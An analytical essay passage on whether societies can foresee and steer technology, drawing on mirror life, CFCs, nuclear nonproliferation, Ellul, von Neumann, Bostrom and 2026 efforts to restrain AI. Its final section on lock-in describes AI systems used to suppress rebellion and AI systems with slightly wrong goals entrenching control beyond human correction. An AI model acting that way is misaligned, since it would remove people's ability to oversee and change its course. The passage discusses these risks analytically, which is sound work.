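This is a counterexample to the premise that, early on, people cannot know enough to justify control. How much they need to know depends on what control costs. If a pause costs $10 million and the possible accident would cost $10 billion, the pause is worthwhile if it has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing the accident. A suspicion too weak to justify a permanent ban can still justify a short pause.

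Asilomar is weaker evidence that early control prevents disasters. The feared accidents never happened, and the authorities began to relax the rules within a few years as experience accumulated. The precautions may have prevented accidents, or the danger may never have existed. Parson allows for a third possibility, that scientists took a dangerous step and were lucky.

### Mirror life

The warning about mirror life came before anyone could make it. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images of each other. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed parts and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror organism would have the opposite form of every such molecule. Chemists can already make some mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

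In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned against creating mirror bacteria, which some of them had hoped to do. In *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them. The bacteria might therefore spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists could not test a mirror bacterium, but they had some indirect evidence. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted the cutting that helps immune cells identify an invader, and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Common bacteria can also grow on nutrients that have no handedness, so their mirror versions might not starve outside a laboratory.

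An early warning may achieve little until someone examines it carefully. According to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), scientists raised the danger as early as 1992, yet public funders in Europe, the United States and China still supported mirror life projects, some as recently as 2019. Adamala and colleagues wrote that nobody had previously completed a thorough analysis of the risks.

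The response since then has been much quicker:

- Several American funders have said they will not pay for work aimed at creating mirror life, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports.
- In June 2025 scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, where the chair of its ethics committee said that such research should not go ahead. Another meeting followed in Manchester, which Gizmodo's *Scientists Gather to Confront the Doomsday Risks of 'Mirror Life'* (2025) covered.
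- In February 2026 the World Health Organization published WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), which found few foreseeable benefits beyond scientific curiosity.
- An international group described on Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* page is preparing recommendations for governments. Its four chairs include the presidents of the European Research Council and of a Chinese research institute in Shenzhen.

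Mirror life still did not exist in November 2026. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 2026) estimated that scientists might be able to develop it in ten to thirty years. The absence of mirror life is almost no evidence yet about whether control works, because Adamala and colleagues had already estimated that the capability was at least a decade away.

Little would be lost by stopping work on mirror bacteria now, because there is no industry to compensate, the work would need large investments, and chemists can make mirror molecules without the bacteria. It is harder to decide which research to forbid. Adamala and colleagues would forbid anyone to make a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but would leave most research on mirror molecules alone. According to WHO, some scientists would stop earlier, at the mirror ribosome, which would build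 mirror proteins inside a cell. Stopping there is safer but gives up more useful research. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports that some people find a self-replicating mirror system attractive for manufacturing or medicine. At a 2026 debate reported in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher, an adviser to that Geneva foundation, preferred a few clear, narrow prohibitions to a sweeping global framework.

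Control could also become harder without entrenchment. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, whom Ireland quotes, warned that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and simpler to create, putting it within reach of more people. In Collingridge's account, control becomes difficult once society depends on a technology. Mirror life could become difficult to control even if nobody depended on it, because there would be too many laboratories to watch.

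### Preferring technologies that are easy to correct

Collingridge himself advised worrying less about predicting harms and more about being able to correct mistakes. According to Genus and Stirling, he wanted mistakes to be quick to discover and cheap to remedy. He called the price of the remedy the control cost. If nobody could estimate it in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, since less money is lost when they fail. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure, and his examples included nuclear power and the Space Shuttle.

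Small units are more flexible, but large ones are often cheaper to run. Suppose a country can build one big power station for $5 billion or a hundred small ones for $60 million each, a total of $6 billion. If the design has a fatal flaw that appears only in use, the country loses $5 billion on the big station. With small ones, it might find the flaw after building ten and lose $600 million. On these figures, the small stations are the better choice if the chance of such a flaw is above about 19 percent.

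Small and numerous units can be harder to control in another way. Parson counts the safety of nuclear power as a success, although Collingridge thought nuclear power showed his dilemma most clearly. Parson's explanation is partly that technically competent organisations run a fairly small number of plants and can build in several layers of protection. Parson cites an estimate that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster will eventually cause about 4,000 deaths from cancer. By another estimate, pollution from American coal plants killed 13,200 people in 2010. Nuclear waste and the spread of weapons material remain less well controlled. Unlike nuclear plants, basic gene-editing kits were available to hobbyists for about $200 when Parson wrote. It would be hard to recall all of these kits, even though each one is easy to throw away.

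People may also misjudge what can be corrected. In 1930, CFCs would have looked like a safe choice because a manufacturer could use a different gas in new refrigerators without rebuilding any wider infrastructure. Changing the refrigerators was fairly easy, but it did not remove the CFCs already in the air.

Mirror life is a harder case still, because people might not survive the first mistake to learn from it. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that adjusting the rules as evidence comes in would offer little protection, because there are few reliable warning signs and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Collingridge's method of trial and error therefore fails here, but his standard for choosing technologies still applies. According to Genus and Stirling, he thought people should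 avoid decisions they cannot take in small steps, and creating a self-replicating organism is surely such a decision.

Genus and Stirling criticize Collingridge mainly on political grounds. He wanted the people whom a technology affects to share in decisions about it, but he did not say how to identify them beforehand or how to give them influence over powerful companies and ministries. If the people a technology harms have no say, it may go uncorrected even when correcting it would be easy.

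### Developing protection first

Another reply is that people can change the order in which technologies arrive. In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Suppose a dangerous technology is twelve years away and the protection against it is fifteen years away, leaving three years of exposure. Bringing the protection forward or delaying the dangerous technology by three years would close the gap. Making all research twice as fast would cut the gap to a year and a half, but the dangerous technology would still arrive first.

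In 2022 the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues distinguished three kinds of protective technology. Some make a dangerous technology safer to use, as the weakened bacteria did after Asilomar. Others defend against its misuse, as vaccines do. The rest replace it, as new refrigerants replaced CFCs. Developing such protections requires less foresight than a ban, because some of them work against many threats. A system that detects any unfamiliar germ is useful even if nobody knows which germ will appear.

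But someone still has to judge which technologies are protective, and the same knowledge can often be used for both protection and harm. Attendees at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) asked what tools could detect mirror molecules or cells. Researchers may need mirror molecules to develop and test such tools, and better ways of making those molecules could also help someone build a mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues would allow research on detection and immune responses only if it doesn't involve making mirror bacteria or their key components, and they want any work on countermeasures to be open and international.

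Protection may also be too weak, or encourage the risk it is meant to reduce. Adamala and colleagues think that mirror antibiotics and resistant crops could save some people and harvests, but that nobody could deploy them throughout the world's ecosystems. Kalra and colleagues warn that some scientists might create mirror life because they believe they can control the risks, and a promising countermeasure could strengthen that belief. In a milder version of this effect, people drive more when their cars use less fuel per mile, which Parson says can cancel up to a third of the fuel saving.

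The history of CFCs suggests that protective technology often depends on control instead of replacing it. Du Pont, the largest producer, worked on substitutes in the late 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely and the substitutes looked too expensive to sell. It resumed in 1986, when an international agreement seemed likely.

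## The argument that no one is able to steer technology

Collingridge worried that control comes too late. Other writers doubt that control makes much difference at any stage, because they think technology follows a course that nobody chose or can change.

### Ellul on technique that adds to itself

The French thinker Jacques Ellul gave this view its best-known form. Writing in the 1950s, Ellul, in *The Technological Society*, used "technique" for every method people have rationally worked out as the most efficient, including methods of management and propaganda as well as machines. He held that technique augments itself, and stated this as two laws. Within a given civilisation, technical progress is irreversible, and it advances in geometric progression. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

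- A new method in one field makes further methods possible in several others, so the number of possible combinations keeps growing.
- Most improvements are small and come from thousands of people, so progress doesn't depend on any one of them.
- Once one method measurably outperforms the rest, people adopt it automatically.
- Technique therefore grows almost without any decisive human intervention.

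Ellul's argument leaves out the cost of testing those combinations. In Weitzman's model, people can afford only some of the tests, so someone has to decide how much to spend. Progress that depends on deliberate funding does not grow by itself, and a legislature could slow it by cutting the budget.

The premise about small improvements shows that no single inventor controls technology, but a parliament or a whole profession can still influence it by changing what thousands of inventors do at once.

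Automatic adoption is the weakest premise, because which method is most efficient depends on which costs people count. Suppose a coal plant produces a unit of electricity for $40 and causes $30 worth of illness, while a cleaner plant produces it for $55 and causes $5 worth. Buyers who see only their bills will choose coal. If the government taxes each plant for the illness it causes, coal costs $70 and the cleaner plant $60, and the same buyers will switch just as automatically.

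Ellul could answer that a tax based on cost-benefit analysis is itself a technique, so technique still determines the decision. But if every deliberate decision counts as more technique, no decision could be evidence against his claim.

Ellul did not think the outcome was fixed. In a foreword to the 1964 American edition, he wrote that his forecast would fail if enough people recognised the threat to their freedom and set out to change course. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* calls it "unjust and superficial" to describe him as a doomsayer. His view was that people were not steering technology, which is a weaker claim than that they could not.

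The American political theorist Langdon Winner developed this weaker claim in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), where he shifted attention from who holds power to what constrains those who hold it. He asked "What governs?" (quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*), meaning whether some conditions govern an advanced society regardless of who is in office. One such condition is "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to fit the means they have (excerpt from Mars Hill Audio). For example, a school may introduce tests to find out what its pupils have learned and end up teaching whatever the tests can measure.

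Winner also wrote of "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking. He thought people had become far better at making technologies than at reflecting on them, and he blamed this partly on the belief that technology develops by its own necessity. If he was right, believing that nobody can steer technology helps to make it true, because people who believe it don't try.

*Effective Resistance to Technology* (Winner, 2024) describes opposition to new devices as commonplace and gives the Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, as the classic case. The Luddites lost, but the farm workers who broke threshing machines in 1830 did better. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that the machines did not return on the old scale for years afterwards. The labourers had plenty of local influence over a technology that was only slightly cheaper than their labour, but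 they could not stop it for good.

### Von Neumann on dangers that cannot be separated out

Von Neumann was more worried about weapons than about efficiency. His 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?* begins with an argument about scale. Because human reaction times and habits stay the same, he argued, people had used faster machines and communications mainly to carry out larger operations in the same time, rather than to finish the same tasks sooner. Armies, companies and states had grown as a result. This expansion had absorbed the strains of new technology for two centuries, but the effects now spanned the Earth and left no room for further expansion.

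He then gave three reasons why governments could not escape the danger by banning the worst technologies. First, useful and harmful techniques are so closely related that nobody can separate them for long. Even military secrecy, he thought, works for perhaps five years. Second, a ban would have to cover the whole world, and any authority strong enough to enforce it would already have solved the international conflicts that made it necessary. Third, a ban on invention would go against the spirit of the industrial age.

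The early history of the atomic bomb fits his estimate for secrecy. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the war, and Bostrom writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that it would have needed only another year or two without its spies. Uranium also fits, because the centrifuges that enrich it for a power station can enrich it for a bomb, and reaching reactor grade takes well over half the work of reaching weapons grade.

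Governments can restrict harmful uses of knowledge without restricting the knowledge itself, if they can tell harmful uses from useful ones. Nuclear power and nuclear weapons depend on the same physics, but inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium and how much of it is missing. Some bans also work without a world government. The agreement to phase out CFCs worked among sovereign states, though CFCs had substitutes and gave no country a military advantage.

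Von Neumann's own forecasts for the years up to 1980 provide a further check. He expected automation and computing to spread through industry, science and planning, and they did. He also wrote that energy might be free within a few decades, "just like the unmetered air". In 1980, after two oil crises, a barrel of oil cost about four times as much as in 1955, after adjusting for inflation, and nuclear power supplied less than a tenth of the world's electricity. He thought people would probably begin to alter the climate deliberately within a few decades, on a scale hard to imagine. According to Rough Type's *The utopia of global warming*, *Life* magazine turned this into a picture of 1980 in which bananas grew in Greenland.

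Von Neumann predicted that governments would exploit climate control once it became possible. No government can yet set the climate of a region. The nearest attempt at climatic warfare was an American programme that seeded clouds over Vietnam to wash out supply roads. A 1977 treaty prohibited the hostile use of such methods, but this is hardly a test of von Neumann's prediction, because the methods never worked well enough for governments to be much tempted to use them.

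His premise about scale has held up better. People have warmed the whole planet without intending to, and von Neumann had already suggested that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might account for some warming. His conclusion was more hopeful than his case against bans suggests. He wrote that "for progress there is no cure", but he thought people could gain relative safety through a long sequence of small, correct decisions. Making such decisions is a kind of steering, though it requires people to notice problems while they can still correct them.

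### The pressure of competition

Von Neumann mentioned in passing that whoever breaks a ban gains an advantage over rivals. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe made this the main mechanism of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes it. He called it "military–economic adaptationism". Countries and companies that refuse a powerful technology lose ground to those that adopt it, so over time most survivors are adopters, regardless of what anyone wanted. Dafoe thought this held mainly on a large scale. A historian who studies one laboratory for ten years will find people making real choices, but those choices may cancel out across whole societies over centuries.

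A simple game shows how competition can prevent an outcome that everyone would prefer to the one they get. Two countries can each build a weapon or abstain. If both abstain, each gets a benefit of 3, and if both build, each gets 1. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country gets one point more by building, whatever the other does, so both build and end up with 1 instead of 3. If other countries impose a penalty of 2 on any country that builds, a lone builder gets only 2, and two builders get −1 each. Each country then gets one point more by abstaining, whatever the other does.

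Competition therefore makes restraint fail only when the technology gives a large advantage soon, those who abstain cannot catch up later by copying it, and no one can detect and punish those who build it. If any of these conditions fails, the pressure to build weakens.

The number of actors matters as well. If three states could build something and each has a 95 percent chance of holding back for a decade, the chance that all three do so is 86 percent. If a hundred laboratories could build it, the chance is about 0.6 percent. (This assumes they decide independently, though in practice one defection would probably provoke others.)

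Bostrom's 2019 paper considers the extreme case of a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, and calls such a technology a black ball. His example is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A government that tried to suppress the secret would have to close physics departments without saying why, and the banned physicists would start guessing the reason. If only one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon whatever the penalty, there would be about 8,000 such people today.

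Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no world body can reliably solve problems between states, and people have a wide range of motives. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

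Bostrom does not conclude that steering technology is impossible. He considers stopping all invention unrealistic and ruinously expensive, but he supports giving up particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make bombs easier to build but would save little on electricity. He also points out that even if every possible technology will arrive eventually, it would still make sense to develop protection first. He argues that a general solution would need extremely effective policing and much stronger global governance, but he says almost nothing about the dangers of either and leaves others to weigh them.

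### Predictable because uncontrollable

If competition and physics leave people no choice, technology should be easier to forecast, because the forecaster can ignore what people decide. The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs, take this position in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses now. They compare civilisation to a stream that barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley floor.

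This conflicts with the claim that nobody can predict or control technology, because it treats technology as predictable in order to argue that nobody can control it. But something isn't predictable just because nobody controls it. For example, nobody can control earthquakes or say when the next large one will come. A forecaster also has to know which technologies physics allows and which will be profitable.

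Barnett and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence. The first is that inventors often reach the same result independently. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult both discovered the modern process for making aluminium in 1886, on different continents, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. The second is that separate civilisations have developed similar technologies and institutions. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found irrigation, cities laid out on a grid, tax officials and a professional army.

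Simultaneous invention is good evidence that a single inventor who holds back will make little difference. It is much weaker evidence that collective restraint would fail, because Bell and Gray faced the same market and the same patent law. If the law had forbidden telephones, both might have stopped.

Luke Drago, who co-founded a different AI company, answered the essay point by point in *Technocalvinism*. He notes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport, and that the Incas loaded goods onto llamas but never hitched them to carts, so these civilisations did not follow the same order as Europe. The convergence was also very slow for a process described as inevitable. Kremer's comparison of regions cut off by rising seas shows that isolated peoples could remain thousands of years apart in technology.

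Drago also argues that people can deliberately make an alternative competitive, as with renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for decades while these were too expensive to compete, and both are now often the cheapest choice. This is a good example of people changing the order in which technologies develop. Barnett and colleagues could accept it, because they allow that people can control technology where close substitutes exist. They claim only that nobody can forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

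Drago objects that this version is unfalsifiable, because if a society forgoes a technology, defenders can say that the technology's advantages were not overwhelming after all. Defenders could answer this objection by listing in advance the technologies whose advantages they consider overwhelming, and then checking whether any society forgoes one.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, points out in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that the argument also treats humanity's poor coordination as permanent, when people could become better at acting together. International inspections of nuclear plants, for example, did not exist before the 1950s.

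The founders of Mechanize would gain if readers believed them. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago remarks that nobody needs to recruit for something that will happen anyway. That is a little unfair, since a company can want to be first to something it considers inevitable. Drago's company would also gain if readers believed the opposite. Commercial interest is a reason to check an argument but doesn't refute it. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, suggest that such disputes are fundamentally disagreements about the history of technology, so the historical cases deserve a closer look.

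### Four cases of restraint

| | Was the restraint deliberate? | How long has it lasted? | Was demand strong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Yes | Since the 1960s | Yes, for many states |
| Human reproductive cloning | Yes | About 30 years | No |
| Supersonic airliners | Partly | About 50 years | Not at the price |
| Firearms in Japan | Partly | Over 200 years | Not in peacetime |

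Nuclear weapons are the best test of whether technology can be steered, because they give an unmatched advantage. Barnett and colleagues choose them for the same reason, and conclude that control failed because many countries built them. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he could imagine a world in the 1970s with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. In 1975 there were six, or seven counting India, which had tested a device the year before. There are nine today, though in 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, cited estimates that 40 or more countries knew how to build them.

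Much of the restraint over nuclear weapons was deliberate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave most countries a reason to accept inspections. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The treaty was not the only cause, because the United States also pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to drop their programmes and offered them protection, which reduced demand for the weapons. Technical difficulty also limited their spread, since bomb material is hard to make and its factories are hard to hide.

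Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons but have not eliminated them. Nine states still have about 12,000 warheads, down from a peak of about 70,000, and a single war could undo decades of success. Still, under a strict version of the competition argument, rivals of nuclear states would build their own bombs or fall behind, but dozens of capable countries have done neither.

Cloning is a much easier case. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, many countries banned the cloning of people. Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018, so cloning a human is probably biologically possible, yet nobody has shown a cloned human. But hardly anyone stood to gain from it. The technique usually fails, childless couples have other options, and a country that cloned its best scientists would wait decades for any benefit, as Barnett and colleagues reasonably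 point out. Even weak demand can break a norm when one person can act alone. Scientists widely agreed that nobody should try to create babies with edited genes yet, but in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first ones, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

People knew that noise was the main harm of supersonic airliners before the aircraft entered service. In 1964 the American government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for months, and about a quarter of the people surveyed said they could never learn to live with the noise. Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and two years later the aviation regulator banned civil supersonic flights over land. Britain and France continued with Concorde, but only 14 entered airline service. They burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet, so cost would probably have kept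 the fleet small even without the ban. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the regulator to lift the ban. The case suggests that people do not build everything they can, but it is weaker evidence that anyone was in control.

Japan is the most dramatic case, but also the most doubtful. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in huge numbers. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) describes how Japan's seventeenth-century rulers confined gun-making to a few places and ordered fewer and fewer guns, until the country had largely gone back to swords. Later historians, including David Howell, have shown that guns never disappeared. Farmers kept many of them to drive off boar and deer, and lords continued to train gunners. Japan also had almost no wars after 1638, so its rulers had little need for better weapons. They gave up mostly the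 large-scale use of guns and their further improvement.

The restraint ended soon after American warships arrived in 1853 and showed how far Japan had fallen behind. This supports Dafoe's mechanism, since the policy survived only while Japan faced no serious foreign rival. But the policy lasted more than two centuries, which is a long time to call a delay.

### Attempts to restrain AI in 2026

AI combines strong demand with intense rivalry between companies and between countries, so restraint should be harder than in any of these cases except nuclear weapons. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were back on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*,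 published by the legal site Lawfare in October 2026, calls the result a licensing system in practice, although a June executive order had called the government's access to new models voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

A government was therefore able to take a leading product off the market at once, even though the company wanted to sell it. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can intervene once a technology is valuable. But the withdrawal lasted 19 days and covered models that already existed. It shows that a state can control who uses a model, but it is little evidence of whether a state could stop companies from developing better ones.

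On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A company could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the limits would change over time.

Any such agreement needs a measure that rivals can check. The suggested measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to 1 in 5, its perplexity falls to 5.

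Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures on this measure and offered to work with OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan also objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. A company could then keep its models' perplexity above the limit while they became better at everything the limit was meant to restrain.

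These objections concern the measure used to set limits, and they don't refute the idea of limits itself. In the two-country game, a penalty for building works only if the other players can tell who has built. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but nobody yet has an equally reliable way to measure a model's abilities. The proposal is evidence that rivals are willing to discuss restraint in public, but in early December it was less than a week old, too recent to show whether they would practise it.

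### Control over nature and control over progress

Jason Crawford rejects the idea that technology is slipping out of control. In *The Surrender of the Gods, Part 1*, published by Roots of Progress, he describes progress as the expansion of human agency. Hunter-gatherers ate what they happened to find and could do nothing about a drought or an epidemic. A medieval farmer had a little more choice, and people in rich countries today can choose their work, their home, their friends and how many children to have. Crawford grants that change has sped up, but argues that people have become better at noticing problems, understanding them and organising a response.

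His best example is the ozone layer. If a Victorian society had used CFCs, skin cancer would have risen for decades without anyone learning why, and people might not have noticed the increase. Modern societies had the instruments to find the cause and the institutions to deal with it. They also invented CFCs, so the example shows growing control over a hazard that progress created.

Crawford also compares epidemics. The Black Death killed 30 percent or more of the populations it reached, the influenza of 1918 about 3 percent and covid about 0.3 percent. The diseases differed, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of better control. Covid's 0.3 percent is about 24 million people. In 2022 Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines had prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year. Without vaccines, the share killed might have been nearly twice as high, but still far below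 that of 1918.

Crawford is surely right that people now have more control over nature and over their own lives. The three arguments against steering are about control over the course of technology as a whole, which can fall while the first kind rises. A family that buys a car gains a great deal of freedom. But when most families have bought one, shops move to the edge of town, bus routes close, and a family that would prefer to live without a car no longer can, though nobody chose this result.

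Giving individuals more power can also reduce the control people have jointly. In Bostrom's example of nuclear weapons that are easy to make, each person has more power than any emperor had, which is why society cannot protect itself. In the ozone case, by contrast, people gained joint control over damage to the ozone layer by accepting a small limit on what they could buy.

Crawford's thesis does cover some collective control. Monitoring networks, scientific institutions and treaties help people act together, and earlier societies had nothing like them. It is difficult to measure whether these abilities have grown faster than the problems. A society can handle drought far better than its ancestors did and still face dangers they could not have created, such as nuclear war.

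In the Foresight Institute podcast *Jason Crawford on how technology expands human choice and control*, Crawford proposes a "thermostat for the Earth". A working thermostat would give humanity more control over the climate than it has ever had. But there is only one climate, and Russia and Bangladesh might want different temperatures. People would need some way to agree on the setting, or whoever held the controls would decide for everyone else.

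### Lock-in

A society with enough control might be able to make its values or institutions very hard to change, a state called lock-in. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI able to do everything people can do would make it possible for lock-in to last millions of years, and perhaps far longer. On their view, the danger is that advanced technology makes the future too easy to control.

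Institutions have always changed partly because people die. Founders cannot choose how their successors will think, officials disobey, and later generations reinterpret the rules. Software can avoid much of this. An AI system that understood the founders' aims could be stored, copied exactly and consulted forever, and other copies could do the work of officials, police and soldiers.

Digital storage can also correct its own errors. Suppose that each copy of a document has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in any year, and that a system compares the copies every year and restores the majority version. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail in the same year, and the chance of that is about 3 in a million. Over a million years, it will probably happen at least once. With seven copies, the chance of a wrong majority in a million years is only about 1 in 29,000.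 These figures assume that the copies fail independently, but a war or a shared software flaw could still destroy them all.

Someone has to enforce a set of values as well as preserve it, so Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution with no serious rival, such as a world government or a lasting alliance of the main powers. It would use its AI systems to detect and prevent rebellion. If it also reached technological maturity, no later invention could surprise it. They argue that this is feasible but do not claim that it is likely.

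This may not even be feasible. The founders would need AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. They would also have to win a contest that competitive pressure would push many others to enter. The stored values would still need interpretation, because a constitution written today would not cover many questions that people will face in a thousand years, and two AI systems faithful to it might answer them differently.

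Bostrom's remedy for a vulnerable world risks lock-in, because policing good enough to stop every would-be mass murderer could also stop every reformer, and a world authority strong enough to enforce a weapons ban could also outlaw its opponents. A society could try to limit this danger by locking in only a few things, such as regular elections and a ban on certain weapons, and leaving everything else open to revision.

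Lock-in can happen even if no founder gets what they want. If companies or armies hand most decisions to AI systems whose goals are slightly wrong, those systems could preserve the wrong goals as reliably as they would the intended ones. The systems would then firmly control the future, but no person would have chosen its direction or be able to change it.
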